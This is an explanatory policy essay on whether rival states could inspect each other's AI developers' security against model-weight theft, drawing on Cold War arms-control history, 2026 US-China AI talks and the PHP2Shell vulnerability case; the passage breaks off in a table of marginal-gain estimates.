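# Reciprocal AI security inspection between states with unequal power to exploit what they learn

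## Why rival states might inspect each other's AI security

Reciprocal AI security inspection is an arrangement under which two rival states would each let the other's inspectors check how well a leading AI developer guards its most capable models against theft and sabotage. No two states have such an arrangement. The idea draws on nuclear arms control, in which American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile bases, and on recent research into how governments might verify AI agreements.

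The simplest case has two states, S and W, each home to one developer at or near the frontier of AI. They sign an agreement with identical duties, under which each sends a team to visit the other's developer and report home on what it saw. S has more exploitation capacity, meaning the ability to turn what inspectors learn into theft, sabotage or the recruitment of insiders. S and W stand for "stronger" and "weaker" in that respect only, and W might well have the larger economy or the better models.

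### What there is to steal

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and a developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the computing. The resulting files can fit on a pocket drive, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's usage rules or customer monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer still has its original and may not notice that a copy exists. Running a large model for many users takes a great many chips, so stolen weights are more useful to a government with data centres than to a criminal gang. But a gang that only wants help with a few cyberattacks needs far fewer chips.

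W might care about the security of S's developer because criminals or a third state could steal the model and may use it against W, which cannot fix S's defences from outside. Governments already describe some of this danger as shared. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that he hoped Washington and Beijing could reach a shared view of the main AI risks, and gave runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, as examples.

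Agreements on AI development are the other reason for states to inspect each other's security. Suppose S and W promise not to release any model above a certain level of capability until it has passed agreed safety tests. If the weights of an untested model leak from S's developer, outsiders can use the model even though neither state broke its promise, and W has held back its own models for nothing. Poor security also makes cheating easier to hide. S could pass the weights to a friendly organisation outside the agreement and claim they were stolen, and W would have trouble telling whether this was true unless it already knew how hard the weights were to steal.

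W's motive is mixed, because its own intelligence services are among the most likely to steal S's weights. W would like S's developer to be secure against everyone except W. Some strategists would go further and deliberately keep rivals' projects vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter each other from a reckless bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, which works only if sabotage remains possible. A state that relies on that threat has little reason to help its rival reach perfect security. Inspections therefore make most sense between states that care more about preventing leaks to third parties or the collapse of an agreement than about keeping their own chances of breaking in.

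### What inspectors would examine

Inspectors would probably begin by asking which machines hold copies of the model weights, how many people and programs can read them, and whether the company limits and logs the data that leaves its networks. They would also want to know who can enter a data centre and who escorts the maintenance crews, because an intruder who can reach the machines can bypass many software protections.

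Staff vetting matters as much as either, since an employee with legitimate access needs no hacking skill to copy the weights. Inspectors could look at background checks and at whether any one person can export the weights without a colleague's approval. Suppliers are harder to inspect. Many developers rent computing from cloud companies and use software and contractors from dozens of firms, so a promise to open a developer to inspection may mean opening businesses that have no part in the agreement. Inspectors could also ask whether chips keep the weights encrypted while they work and whether anyone could have tampered with equipment before delivery. On all of these, they could read documents, interview staff or, with the company's consent, stage a test attack.

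Inspectors could not count copies of a file the way arms inspectors count missiles. Arms inspectors can check the number of missiles at a base against a declaration because each missile is in one place, whereas a file can be copied anywhere. Inspectors can judge how well a company protects the copies it shows them, and can gather evidence about its habits from logs and interviews, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. Their findings also describe the company only on the day of the visit, and a new supplier or a careless software update could make them out of date within a week.

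Most of the information inspectors would collect incidentally, such as a site's layout or the names of its suppliers, would also be useful to a thief. Arms control scholars call this the transparency–security trade-off.

### The usual yardstick

Calling an AI developer secure means little without specifying the attacker. Most of the field uses the security scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a model's weights and defined five security levels, each by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer at that level could probably withstand.

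| Level | Attacker the developer can probably withstand | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
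| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of the industry's reach in 2024 and would probably take help from national security agencies.

The security level S and W choose determines what sort of agreement they are making. If they only want to keep weights away from criminals, level 3 is enough, and inspectors need only check fairly ordinary controls. If they want assurance against any state, they need level 4 or 5, and each side's inspectors would be checking defences that must withstand attacks by their own government.

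Developers' published accounts of their own security fit this scale unevenly. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, adopted a stricter security standard that covers criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets. It expressly excludes state programmes that target the company with novel methods or by compromising insiders. The standard therefore aims for roughly level 3 and leaves out the attackers of most interest to a rival government. In its safety framework of the same year, Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly and recommends higher ones as models approach certain dangerous capabilities. Companies revise such documents often, so these two are better evidence of the kind of claims developers make than of the protection in force at the end of 2026. Both are also the companies' descriptions of their own work, which inspections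 are meant to check.

Chinese developers have disclosed less that outsiders could use to place them on the scale. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, but the passages on security are general. Several leading Chinese firms also publish the weights of their main models for anyone to download. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had fought off an attack with the help of an open Chinese model after the safeguards on closed American models got in the way.

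Open publication upsets the symmetry of the S and W case. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, so inspections can help protect only unreleased models. If one country's firms publish most of their best work and the other's publish little, equal access to "the leading developer" covers very different amounts of secret material.

### Other ways of finding out

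A state can learn something about a rival's AI developers without permission, through satellites, intercepted communications and spies. This unilateral monitoring works well for things that are large or that many people talk about. A new data centre is hard to hide from a satellite, and so are its power lines and cooling plant. Security is much harder to monitor this way. Satellite images don't show how a company vets its engineers, and the direct way to find out from outside whether a network resists intrusion is to try to break in, which the other side will understandably treat as an attack. The strongest argument for inspection by consent is that it can supply knowledge a state could otherwise get only by acting as an intruder.

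S and W could instead hand the job to a third party, such as an international agency or a neutral country. Inspectors would report a conclusion to both governments and keep the details to themselves, so neither rival's services would see the other's defences at first hand. It would be hard to find an inspector whom both sides trust to be competent and discreet, since an agency's staff have nationalities too and its files would be an attractive target. Politics in 2026 makes the search harder. Roytburg notes that in July China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, gave the American position that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a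 super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Research on verifying AI agreements mostly concerns rules about training and deploying models, and treats security as a precondition for those rules. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart survey ways for countries to check each other's claims. They find that many of the best technical methods do not exist yet, but that greater access, especially physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. Their hope that ambitious agreements are feasible therefore depends partly on states letting foreign inspectors into very sensitive buildings.

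*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to overseeing large-scale AI work while keeping its contents confidential. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. It adds that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

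The equipment in such verification schemes monitors only particular chips in known places. If someone copies a model's weights out and runs them on other chips, even a perfect record from the monitored data centre will not show it. Monitors can also be tampered with if the building and the chips around them are poorly protected. So a state that wants to rely on this kind of verification needs to know how secure the other side's weights and data centres are, which the monitoring data alone cannot show.

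### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most, have started to talk about AI, though not about inspecting each other's AI security. In September 2026 Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held what China's commerce ministry described as the first dialogue on AI, as part of regular trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that week President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two sides announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Beijing calls the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which give the date of the next exchange as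 "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

Neither government's announcement mentions inspections. The incident channel comes closest, because a rival would want to hear quickly about a theft of model weights, but nobody has said publicly whether a theft would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported in mid-November that the governments had not stated who would staff the channel, what would make an incident reportable or what should follow an alert. The channel would also carry only what the sender chose to send, and a government whose leading developer had just had its best model stolen would have strong reasons not to report it.

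American plans for the November exchange went a little further. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would cover how models behave but not how companies guard them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation might begin with small amounts of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could slow even that, according to EconoTimes. The strongest public call for more came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who urged the UN Security Council in September to work towards systems with which governments could verify each other's commitments, Roytburg reports.

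Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's more specific claim that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

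It is unclear whether the promised exchange in the dialogue took place. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may regard the summit as the exchange. But neither Xi's side nor Bessent described a separate session afterwards, and on 24 November an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

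## Equal rules and equal exposure

If S and W ever negotiated mutual inspections, their diplomats would probably start from identical terms, such as five days at each side's developer. An agreement has *formal reciprocity* when both sides have the same inspection rights and duties. Anyone can check this by reading the text, and governments can easily defend it at home because neither has accepted anything its rival refused.

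Two states have *balanced exposure* when inspections leave both at a similar risk of harm, whatever the rules are. Nobody can tell from a treaty whether they do, because the risk depends on what each side's spies already know and how good its hackers are, and governments keep both secret.

An agreement can have equal rules without equal exposure, and the reverse. Suppose states S and W exchange five-day visits, but only S's intelligence services can use what they learn to carry out a theft. The agreement is formally reciprocal, but W carries nearly all the risk. If W instead limited S's inspectors to one day while its own kept five, the risks might be about equal under unequal rules.

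Occasionally an agreement has both equal rules and equal exposure. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 let its parties inspect one another's stations, and the Soviet Union signed it while it was refusing inspections at home. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), treat this as a sign that Moscow did not object to inspection on principle. Antarctic stations held few military secrets, so equal rules exposed both sides only slightly, and about equally.

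A state can also offer equal rules without wanting them. Coe and Vaynman report that American negotiators in the Cold War sometimes proposed inspections they would have considered unsafe on American territory, because they were confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad for it.

### Why equal visits give unequal results

People who complain that inspections favour one side may mean that one country has more to reveal, that its rival already knows more, or that its rival can do more with what it learns. The same inspections can favour one country in one of these ways and its rival in another.

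How much an inspection reveals depends partly on how a country is organised. In 1984 the US Defense Department wanted a chemical weapons treaty to give inspectors unimpeded access to all military or government-owned facilities. The clause would have set the same rule for both superpowers, but it would have opened far more of the Soviet Union, where the state owned practically all industry, than of the United States, where private companies owned most chemical plants. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed the idea because a mere complaint about chemical weapons could have let Soviet inspectors into unrelated American military and intelligence sites.

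That objection is about secrets that happen to be kept near whatever is being inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do more harm to a country where the military owns the relevant sites and the government controls the press than to one where civilian firms own them and newspapers report freely. Likewise, a developer that keeps its model weights in its own building would have less to lose from an inspection than one that shares a data centre with the armed forces.

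A state gains little from inspecting what it already knows about a rival. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed letting American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's countries. Moscow refused, calling it spying. The offer was formally reciprocal, but Soviet officers could already learn much about where American factories and airfields were from published maps and newspapers. American officers could not do the same for the Soviet Union, and satellite photography was still some years away.

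American intelligence had looked into how much its own country revealed publicly. *The Yale Report*, by Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, describes a 627-page account of US combat forces as they stood on 1 September 1951, which academics compiled from open sources. Any state with access to those sources and enough time could have compiled much the same account.

Even with equal rules and equal exposure, states can differ in their capacity to exploit what they learn, and Soviet officials seem to have worried a great deal about this inequality. A top-secret American paper from 1963 attributed their main objection to inspections to military vulnerability, since access to Soviet territory might show the United States more targets and so help it destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so even if each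 side had learned the locations of the same number of launch sites, the Americans could have done more with the information.

A made-up example shows how the inequalities combine. Suppose each side's inspectors see 100 facts that would help a thief. S's services already knew 60 of the facts about W's developer, while W's services knew only 10 of the facts about S's developer. S can act on half of what it newly learns and W on a tenth, so S gains 20 facts it can use and W gains 9.

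| | S inspects W's developer | W inspects S's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Useful facts in view | 100 | 100 |
| Already known | 60 | 10 |
| Newly learned | 40 | 90 |
| Newly learned and usable | 20 | 9 |

W learns more than twice as many new facts as S, but S learns more than twice as many that it can use. A minister in either country could truthfully complain that the other side had gained more. To equalize the number of usable facts, W could show S's inspectors 45 facts instead of 100. If S already knew the same share of them, it would learn 18 and could use 9, as many as W. This would balance exposure but give up formal reciprocity.

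Real findings vary in value. One fact in a hundred may be worth more than the other 99, and a theft from the developer with the better models does more damage.

### The CIA's estimate of 1951

The CIA did a qualitative version of this exercise in May 1951 in Special Estimate 4 (SE-4), *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*. The analysts assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would declare all their forces and weapons in phases, including atomic weapons, and let inspectors check the declarations. They asked how this would affect each side's intelligence.

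On 7 November 1951 President Truman announced that the United States, Britain and France would propose to the United Nations a balanced reduction of all armaments, according to a transcript at the Truman Library (1951). Their plan called for disclosure and inspection in stages. The Soviet Union rejected it nine days later, so the CIA's forecasts were never tested.

The CIA expected the advantage to change hands from one field to another.

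| What inspectors would learn about | Side with more to gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early phases, limited to the least sensitive information | United States | The Soviet Union already had far more information on its rival |
| Later phases | Soviet Union, as a growing danger | Phasing would get harder as the information got more sensitive |
| Atomic research | Soviet Union | Its intelligence on the subject was limited |
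| Other research, manufacturing processes and new weapons | Soviet Union, by implication | The CIA saw these as the measure of American technological superiority |
| Collateral information | United States | Soviet society was closed |

The same reasoning about prior knowledge produces opposite answers in different rows. In general, Moscow already knew a lot about America and had less to learn. Atomic research was an exception, and the analysts thought that detailed inspection there would let the Soviet Union "gain heavily", a phrase Coe and Vaynman quote from the estimate's discussion. The judgement presumably concerned what Moscow had not yet stolen. Soviet spies had copied a good deal of the wartime bomb project, but Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important of them, had been in a British prison since 1950, and American laboratories had moved on to newer designs.

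*Collateral information* is whatever inspectors learn beyond the question they were sent to answer. The CIA's examples included economic conditions, weapon quality, training standards and equipment maintenance. An American officer on his way to count Soviet tanks would notice the state of the roads and whether the trucks ran. A Soviet officer on a similar inspection in Ohio would also notice such things, but he could have read about most of them in local newspapers.

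The analysts then proposed that inspectors see the least sensitive information first, and count and measure weapons without studying how well they performed. They also proposed that the census exclude research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons, and that both countries carry out each step at the same time. Each rule is formally reciprocal, but together they favour the United States. For example, neither side's inspectors could enter a weapons laboratory, which protected the side with the better laboratories. Whoever chooses what equal rules cover can therefore do much to determine who benefits.

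The CIA wanted an American advantage rather than balanced exposure, and said so fairly openly. It also doubted that its scheme would work, because it would be extremely hard to stop Soviet inspectors from learning in an early phase what the Americans meant to reveal later or never. For example, inspectors counting missiles would also see what kind they were.

S and W could copy some of this. They could start with the least sensitive questions, such as whether a developer has a written security policy, and inspect on the same days. They could not keep out all sensitive information, because that is what a security inspection examines. If inspectors ask whether any one person can copy the weights out alone, a good design might withhold collateral information, such as the names of the staff who hold the keys. But if the answer is yes, that alone is useful to a thief.

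In 1954 the CIA reviewed SE-4 for its director. The agency again assessed which side would gain from inspections in important areas, including nuclear and conventional military research, and warned, in almost the same words as in 1951, of a "grave danger" that the Soviet Union would succeed in exploiting them. The repetition suggests that the agency had not changed its mind, but it adds little independent evidence that the agency was right. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in the meantime, so it probably had less to learn from American atomic laboratories than in 1951. Any estimate of who gains from inspections becomes outdated in this way, because each side keeps learning by other means.

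SE-4 is also a limited guide to differences in the ability to exploit information. Its conclusions mostly compare the value of the information each side would obtain, and do not separately assess which side could do more with the same fact. SE-4 also starts from the conviction that Moscow would sign and carry out any agreement in bad faith, and no comparable Soviet estimate is public. If Soviet analysts made the same comparison, they may well have concluded that the Americans would gain more.

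The American government used similar reasoning outside arms control. In the 1950s it demanded reciprocity from Moscow for every privilege it granted to Soviet visitors on scientific and technical exchanges, according to the CIA's *East West Exchange Visits*. Intelligence officials hoped to use this demand to arrange tours of Soviet installations that no American had visited. A one-for-one exchange suited them if the Soviet visitors mostly saw places that Moscow could already read about.

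### Empty shelves and distant islands

In the Cold War cases the inspected side mostly feared for its secrets, such as a new weapon or the location of a base. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections as part of any general limit on armaments, because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a different fear, that inspectors would find weaknesses in its forces. Inspectors would have seen how low its stocks were. From 1919 to 1932 British governments had told the armed services to plan on there being no major war for ten years, and the services had bought accordingly.

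The inspections would have been formally reciprocal, with every power opening its depots. A state with full depots could have accepted this, and might even have welcomed the chance to impress its rivals. For Britain, the visits threatened to confirm a weakness that others only suspected. Foreign governments could guess from its published defence budgets that supplies were short, but a rival that had seen the shelves would have less reason for caution and could press harder in a crisis. An almost empty depot can be more damaging to show than a full one, so "how much there is to see" does not mean how much equipment a country has.

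AI developers are in much the same position. A company with excellent security loses little when a rival confirms it, while a company with poor security has the most to hide and most needs an inspection, at least if W's aim is to keep S's models away from criminals.

However, people who fear that inspections will show weakness are sometimes protecting themselves rather than the country. When the Soviet leadership debated inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that resistance to inspections had basically been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman think he meant weaknesses that threatened certain leaders' jobs more than the state's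 security. A company that objects to security inspections may likewise be protecting its share price, and its government would be wise to check before treating the objection as a matter of national security.

Between the wars, the United States also worried about what Japan would learn of the defences of the Philippines, then an American possession. The main inequality was geographic. Japan held Taiwan, a few hundred miles from the main Philippine island, and could have acted quickly on a report about that island's guns and garrisons. The United States could have used an equally detailed report on a Japanese island base only after sending a fleet across the Pacific. The Americans would therefore have been at greater risk even with equal visits and equal knowledge.

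Refusing inspections did not keep the Philippines safe. Japan invaded in December 1941 and had conquered the islands by the following May, without ever having had a right to inspect them. Either it had learned enough by other means or it did not need to know much. A government that refuses inspections should therefore ask what its rival could do without them, since refusal prevents only the additional harm that inspections would make possible.

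### One report, two readers

Suppose an inspection team writes a report on the security of one AI developer and gives identical copies to two foreign governments. The report describes some outdated software, the layout of the main data centre, the suppliers that service it, and how many people can approve a transfer of the model weights. If one government has a large hacking service and the other has none, has the arrangement treated them fairly?

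If equal treatment means the *same access*, the two governments clearly received it, since they got the same pages on the same day. If it means the *same knowledge gained*, the government without hackers probably did better, because the other government's hacking service may have been watching the developer for years and already known half of what the pages contained. If it means the *same harm risked*, the treatment was unequal from the developer's side, because the hacking service's copy is much more dangerous to it.

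The government without hackers could still do harm with the report. It could recruit an employee whose role the report reveals, hire a criminal group, or give its copy to an ally. It might also build a hacking service in a few years. By then the outdated software would be gone, but the data centre would probably have the same layout. Its limited ability to exploit the report makes it a less dangerous recipient only for now, and only as long as it keeps the report to itself.

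The state with less ability to exploit what it learns may also benefit less from inspections. Judging whether a defence would stop a skilled attacker takes much the same expertise as attacking it, so a government without such experts may not be able to tell from the inspection report whether the model is safe from theft, while a government with a hacking service can. Because the same skills make a state both a more dangerous inspector and a better one, sending less skilled inspectors to reduce the danger would also make the inspections less useful.

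Each standard of fairness has drawbacks as a basis for a treaty. Same access is the only one that two rivals can write down and check without revealing secrets, but it ignores what W fears.

A rule that S and W must gain the same knowledge would require them to tell each other what their spies had already found out, which neither would do honestly. It would also have the perverse result that the state that had suffered more from spying would have to reveal more to inspectors. If S had already penetrated W's developer, S would learn little from a normal visit, so W would have to show it more to make up the difference.

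Equal risk of harm comes closest to what governments care about, but they would have to agree on how good each other's hackers are. W would have a reason to exaggerate S's abilities, and S to play them down. Equal risk can also be a bad outcome. If inspections made it easy for each side to steal the other's best model, the risks would be balanced, but both sides would be worse off than without inspections. Conversely, if inspections gave away almost nothing, W could accept S gaining twice as much.

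So S and W would probably have to negotiate over access and assess harm privately. W has to decide whether the assurance it gets about S's developer is worth the harm it risks. It can do so without S accepting its estimate of the danger, and without knowing whether S gains more from the deal.

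## How a security finding becomes an intelligence gain

To estimate the harm it risks, W needs to know how an inspector's written finding can lead to a theft. S's intelligence services must first complete several steps, each requiring a different ability.

### Why this is harder than counting missiles

An arms inspector's count of the missiles at a base is of limited use to anyone planning an attack. The hosts worry more about what else he might learn, which they can limit by choosing his route and covering unrelated equipment, while still letting him count the missiles accurately.

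Mark Daley, a professor at Canada's Western University, treats this separation as the main engineering problem in monitoring AI. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, so a rival can watch it from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so checking it means entering a working business full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley puts large AI data centres somewhere between the two because they are easy to see but mix permitted research with commercial and military work.

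A security inspection is harder than any of these because the fact inspectors need to establish is often itself the secret. If they ask whether one person can copy the weights alone, for example, covering the surrounding equipment would not hide the answer. S's services would learn even from a bare "fail" that an attack on this developer was likely to succeed, and a "pass" might lead them to target its suppliers instead.

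A developer, however, can sometimes fix a flaw in an afternoon if the inspectors report it, whereas a missile base commander cannot move a silo that quickly. AI inspections, unlike missile counts, can therefore leave the inspected side better protected.

Security advice is also much safer to share than inspection results, because explaining how a safeguard works doesn't involve letting a rival test your own. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets.

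Bucknall and colleagues also warn that cooperation gives rivals opportunities for deliberate harm, such as hiding a backdoor in infrastructure they build together. An inspector with physical access to the machines poses a similar danger even if he learns nothing. Hosts can reduce that risk by escorting inspectors and supplying the equipment, but inspectors can still remember what they see.

### From a report to a theft

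Suppose S's inspectors learn that W's developer runs outdated software on one server, that an outside firm maintains the machines that hold the weights, and that only four people can approve a transfer of the weights.

The inspectors first have to recognise what matters and report it to their government. This takes much the same expertise as an attack.

Their government then has to pass the report to its intelligence services. Whether it does depends more on law and bureaucratic habit than on skill. A determined government could keep the report from the services by locking it in a foreign ministry safe. But it would probably have recruited some of its inspectors from those services, since few other people have the right training, and they would remember the findings when they went back.

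The services next combine the findings with what they already have. The name of a maintenance firm means little alone, but a service that broke into that firm two years ago may hold its staff list and work schedules. Daley argues that even narrow data from AI monitoring can reveal a developer's plans once analysts combine it with information on power use, satellite images, hiring and publications. A state also has to consider what a rival may later work out from stored data with better tools. This work requires large archives and people or software able to search them. The services with the largest archives can learn the most from a new fact, but they are also the most likely to have it already.

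An intelligence service can turn knowledge into access by attacking the software or recruiting an insider. Attacking software requires engineers who can exploit a known flaw reliably on someone else's system without setting off alarms. Recruitment requires no hacking. The inspection report narrows several thousand employees to the four whose approval counts, and the service then needs officers who can reach one of them, something to offer or threaten, and patience. A state with mediocre hackers may be good at this, particularly if some of the developer's staff have relatives or business interests on its territory. W's exploitation capacity may therefore be greater than its hacking skill would suggest.

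Finally, the service must act before the finding goes out of date. To steal a model, it must also get a very large file out unnoticed and have enough chips to run the model. Sabotage requires neither, which is one reason a state without large data centres can still be dangerous.

Exploitation capacity therefore consists of several abilities, and a state can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, excellent hackers can do little with a report that takes a year to reach them.

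### Expiring and lasting findings

Some findings stop being useful once the developer fixes the problem, but others stay useful for years because they describe how the company is built and run.

| Finding | What makes it out of date | Likely life if the developer acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated software on a server | Installing the update | Hours to weeks |
| One person can copy the weights alone | A new approval rule | Days to months |
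| A flaw in a supplier's product | A fix from the supplier | Weeks to months |
| Which firms maintain the machines | New contracts | A year or more |
| Who holds which role | Staff turnover | A year or more |
| Layout of the data centre | Rebuilding or moving | Many years |

The lifetimes are rough estimates, and the developer can shorten most of them at some expense. It could change all its suppliers after every inspection, but that would be impractical.

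Findings that expire can give immediate access, while lasting findings rarely do but can make every later attempt easier, including attempts that rely on flaws nobody has found yet. Information about staff roles can stay useful after people leave their jobs, because they still remember how the company's approvals worked.

Developers will prioritize expiring findings because these look most alarming and the company can act on them. If repairs are quick, though, most of the remaining danger comes from lasting findings. An inspection design in which developers fix flaws before the inspectors go home mainly addresses expiring findings.

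### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case shows how quickly a security finding can lose its value and who uses it first. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, repaired two flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a website's server. The researchers who reported the flaws were trying to help, and no rival state was inspecting anything, but there was still a race to repair websites before attackers could exploit the flaws.

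According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer came across the underlying problem in 2024 while fixing an issue found by an outside audit. Colleagues suspected that an attacker could exploit it, but nobody found a way. The team could not agree on a repair, and work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.

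So a weakness that looked unusable in 2024 was usable in 2026. Calif had used one of OpenAI's models, according to David Pearlman's *PHP2Shell: The Patch Is the Starting Gun* (2026), so better tools probably account for some of the change. W should be wary of treating a finding as harmless because S cannot use it yet. The two simultaneous reports are a reason to worry less about what S gains from an inspection, since S's services might well find a flaw on their own if two teams found it on the same day. The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams probably relied on similar models.

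The repair took 71 days. Pearlman says it involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. The people involved kept the flaws secret for most of that time, but on 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack, and the next morning another company released software containing the fix before the official announcement.

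*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team as saying that an attacker tried the flaw on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix came out. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. It may have leaked, or the attacker may have found it independently. An inspection would add a foreign government to those who know about a flaw, which makes both leaks and accusations of leaking more likely.

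Releasing the repair showed everyone where the flaws had been. Mass activity by attackers began shortly afterwards, while many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm it was installed (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*). A month later the PHP developers had to release another repair because one of the original repairs was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

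Even so, most attackers failed. Two days after the release, dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that no attempt had succeeded, and argued that most of the published attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by GreyNoise, a firm that runs decoy servers to observe attackers, dates the first successful break-in to one of the firm's decoys to 28 October. By then at least one group had broken into real servers. Tsai quotes the security firm Dream, whose researchers found traces on 25 October of what appeared to be a Chinese campaign, assisted by AI, that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them on a network affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, gives the total as 24 firewalls. The attackers had combined the PHP flaws with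 a separate flaw in the servers' operating system.

With roughly the same public information, most attackers failed, but one group entered about two dozen systems within days. This is about as clear as public evidence of exploitation capacity gets, although it rests on one firm's account, and "appeared to be Chinese" does not mean the Chinese state was responsible.

An AI developer would probably do better than the average website owner. It ought to know what software each of its machines runs, and could install a repair within hours. But for software that thousands of organisations share, it must wait for the makers to produce the repair. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has traditionally given makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project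 Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. The PHP repair would have met the 90-day deadline but missed both new ones.

### Estimating the marginal gain

The *marginal gain* from inspection is what a state can do with inspection findings beyond what its services could have done without them. For a single finding, four numbers give a rough estimate:

marginal gain = chance the finding is new to the service × chance it yields access × chance it survives until used × value of the target

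Each chance is calculated given that the earlier conditions hold, so the second is the chance that a *new* finding yields access. Value is what the target is worth to the thief, in arbitrary units.

The numbers in this example are invented. S's services already know a lot about W's developer, so the chance that a finding is new to them is only 0.3. They are skilled, and have a 0.5 chance of turning a new finding into access. The finding has a 0.4 chance of still being usable when they act on it, and W's model is worth 50. S's expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 3.0.

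W's services know much less about S's developer, so a finding has a 0.8 chance of being new to them. They are less skilled, so they have only a 0.15 chance of turning it into access. The chance of survival is the same, 0.4, but S's model is better and worth 100. W's gain is 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.4 × 100 = 4.8.

The stronger service gains less here because it already knew more and its target is worth less. Fairly small changes to the numbers would reverse this result.

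| Change from the starting numbers | S's gain | W's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.8 |
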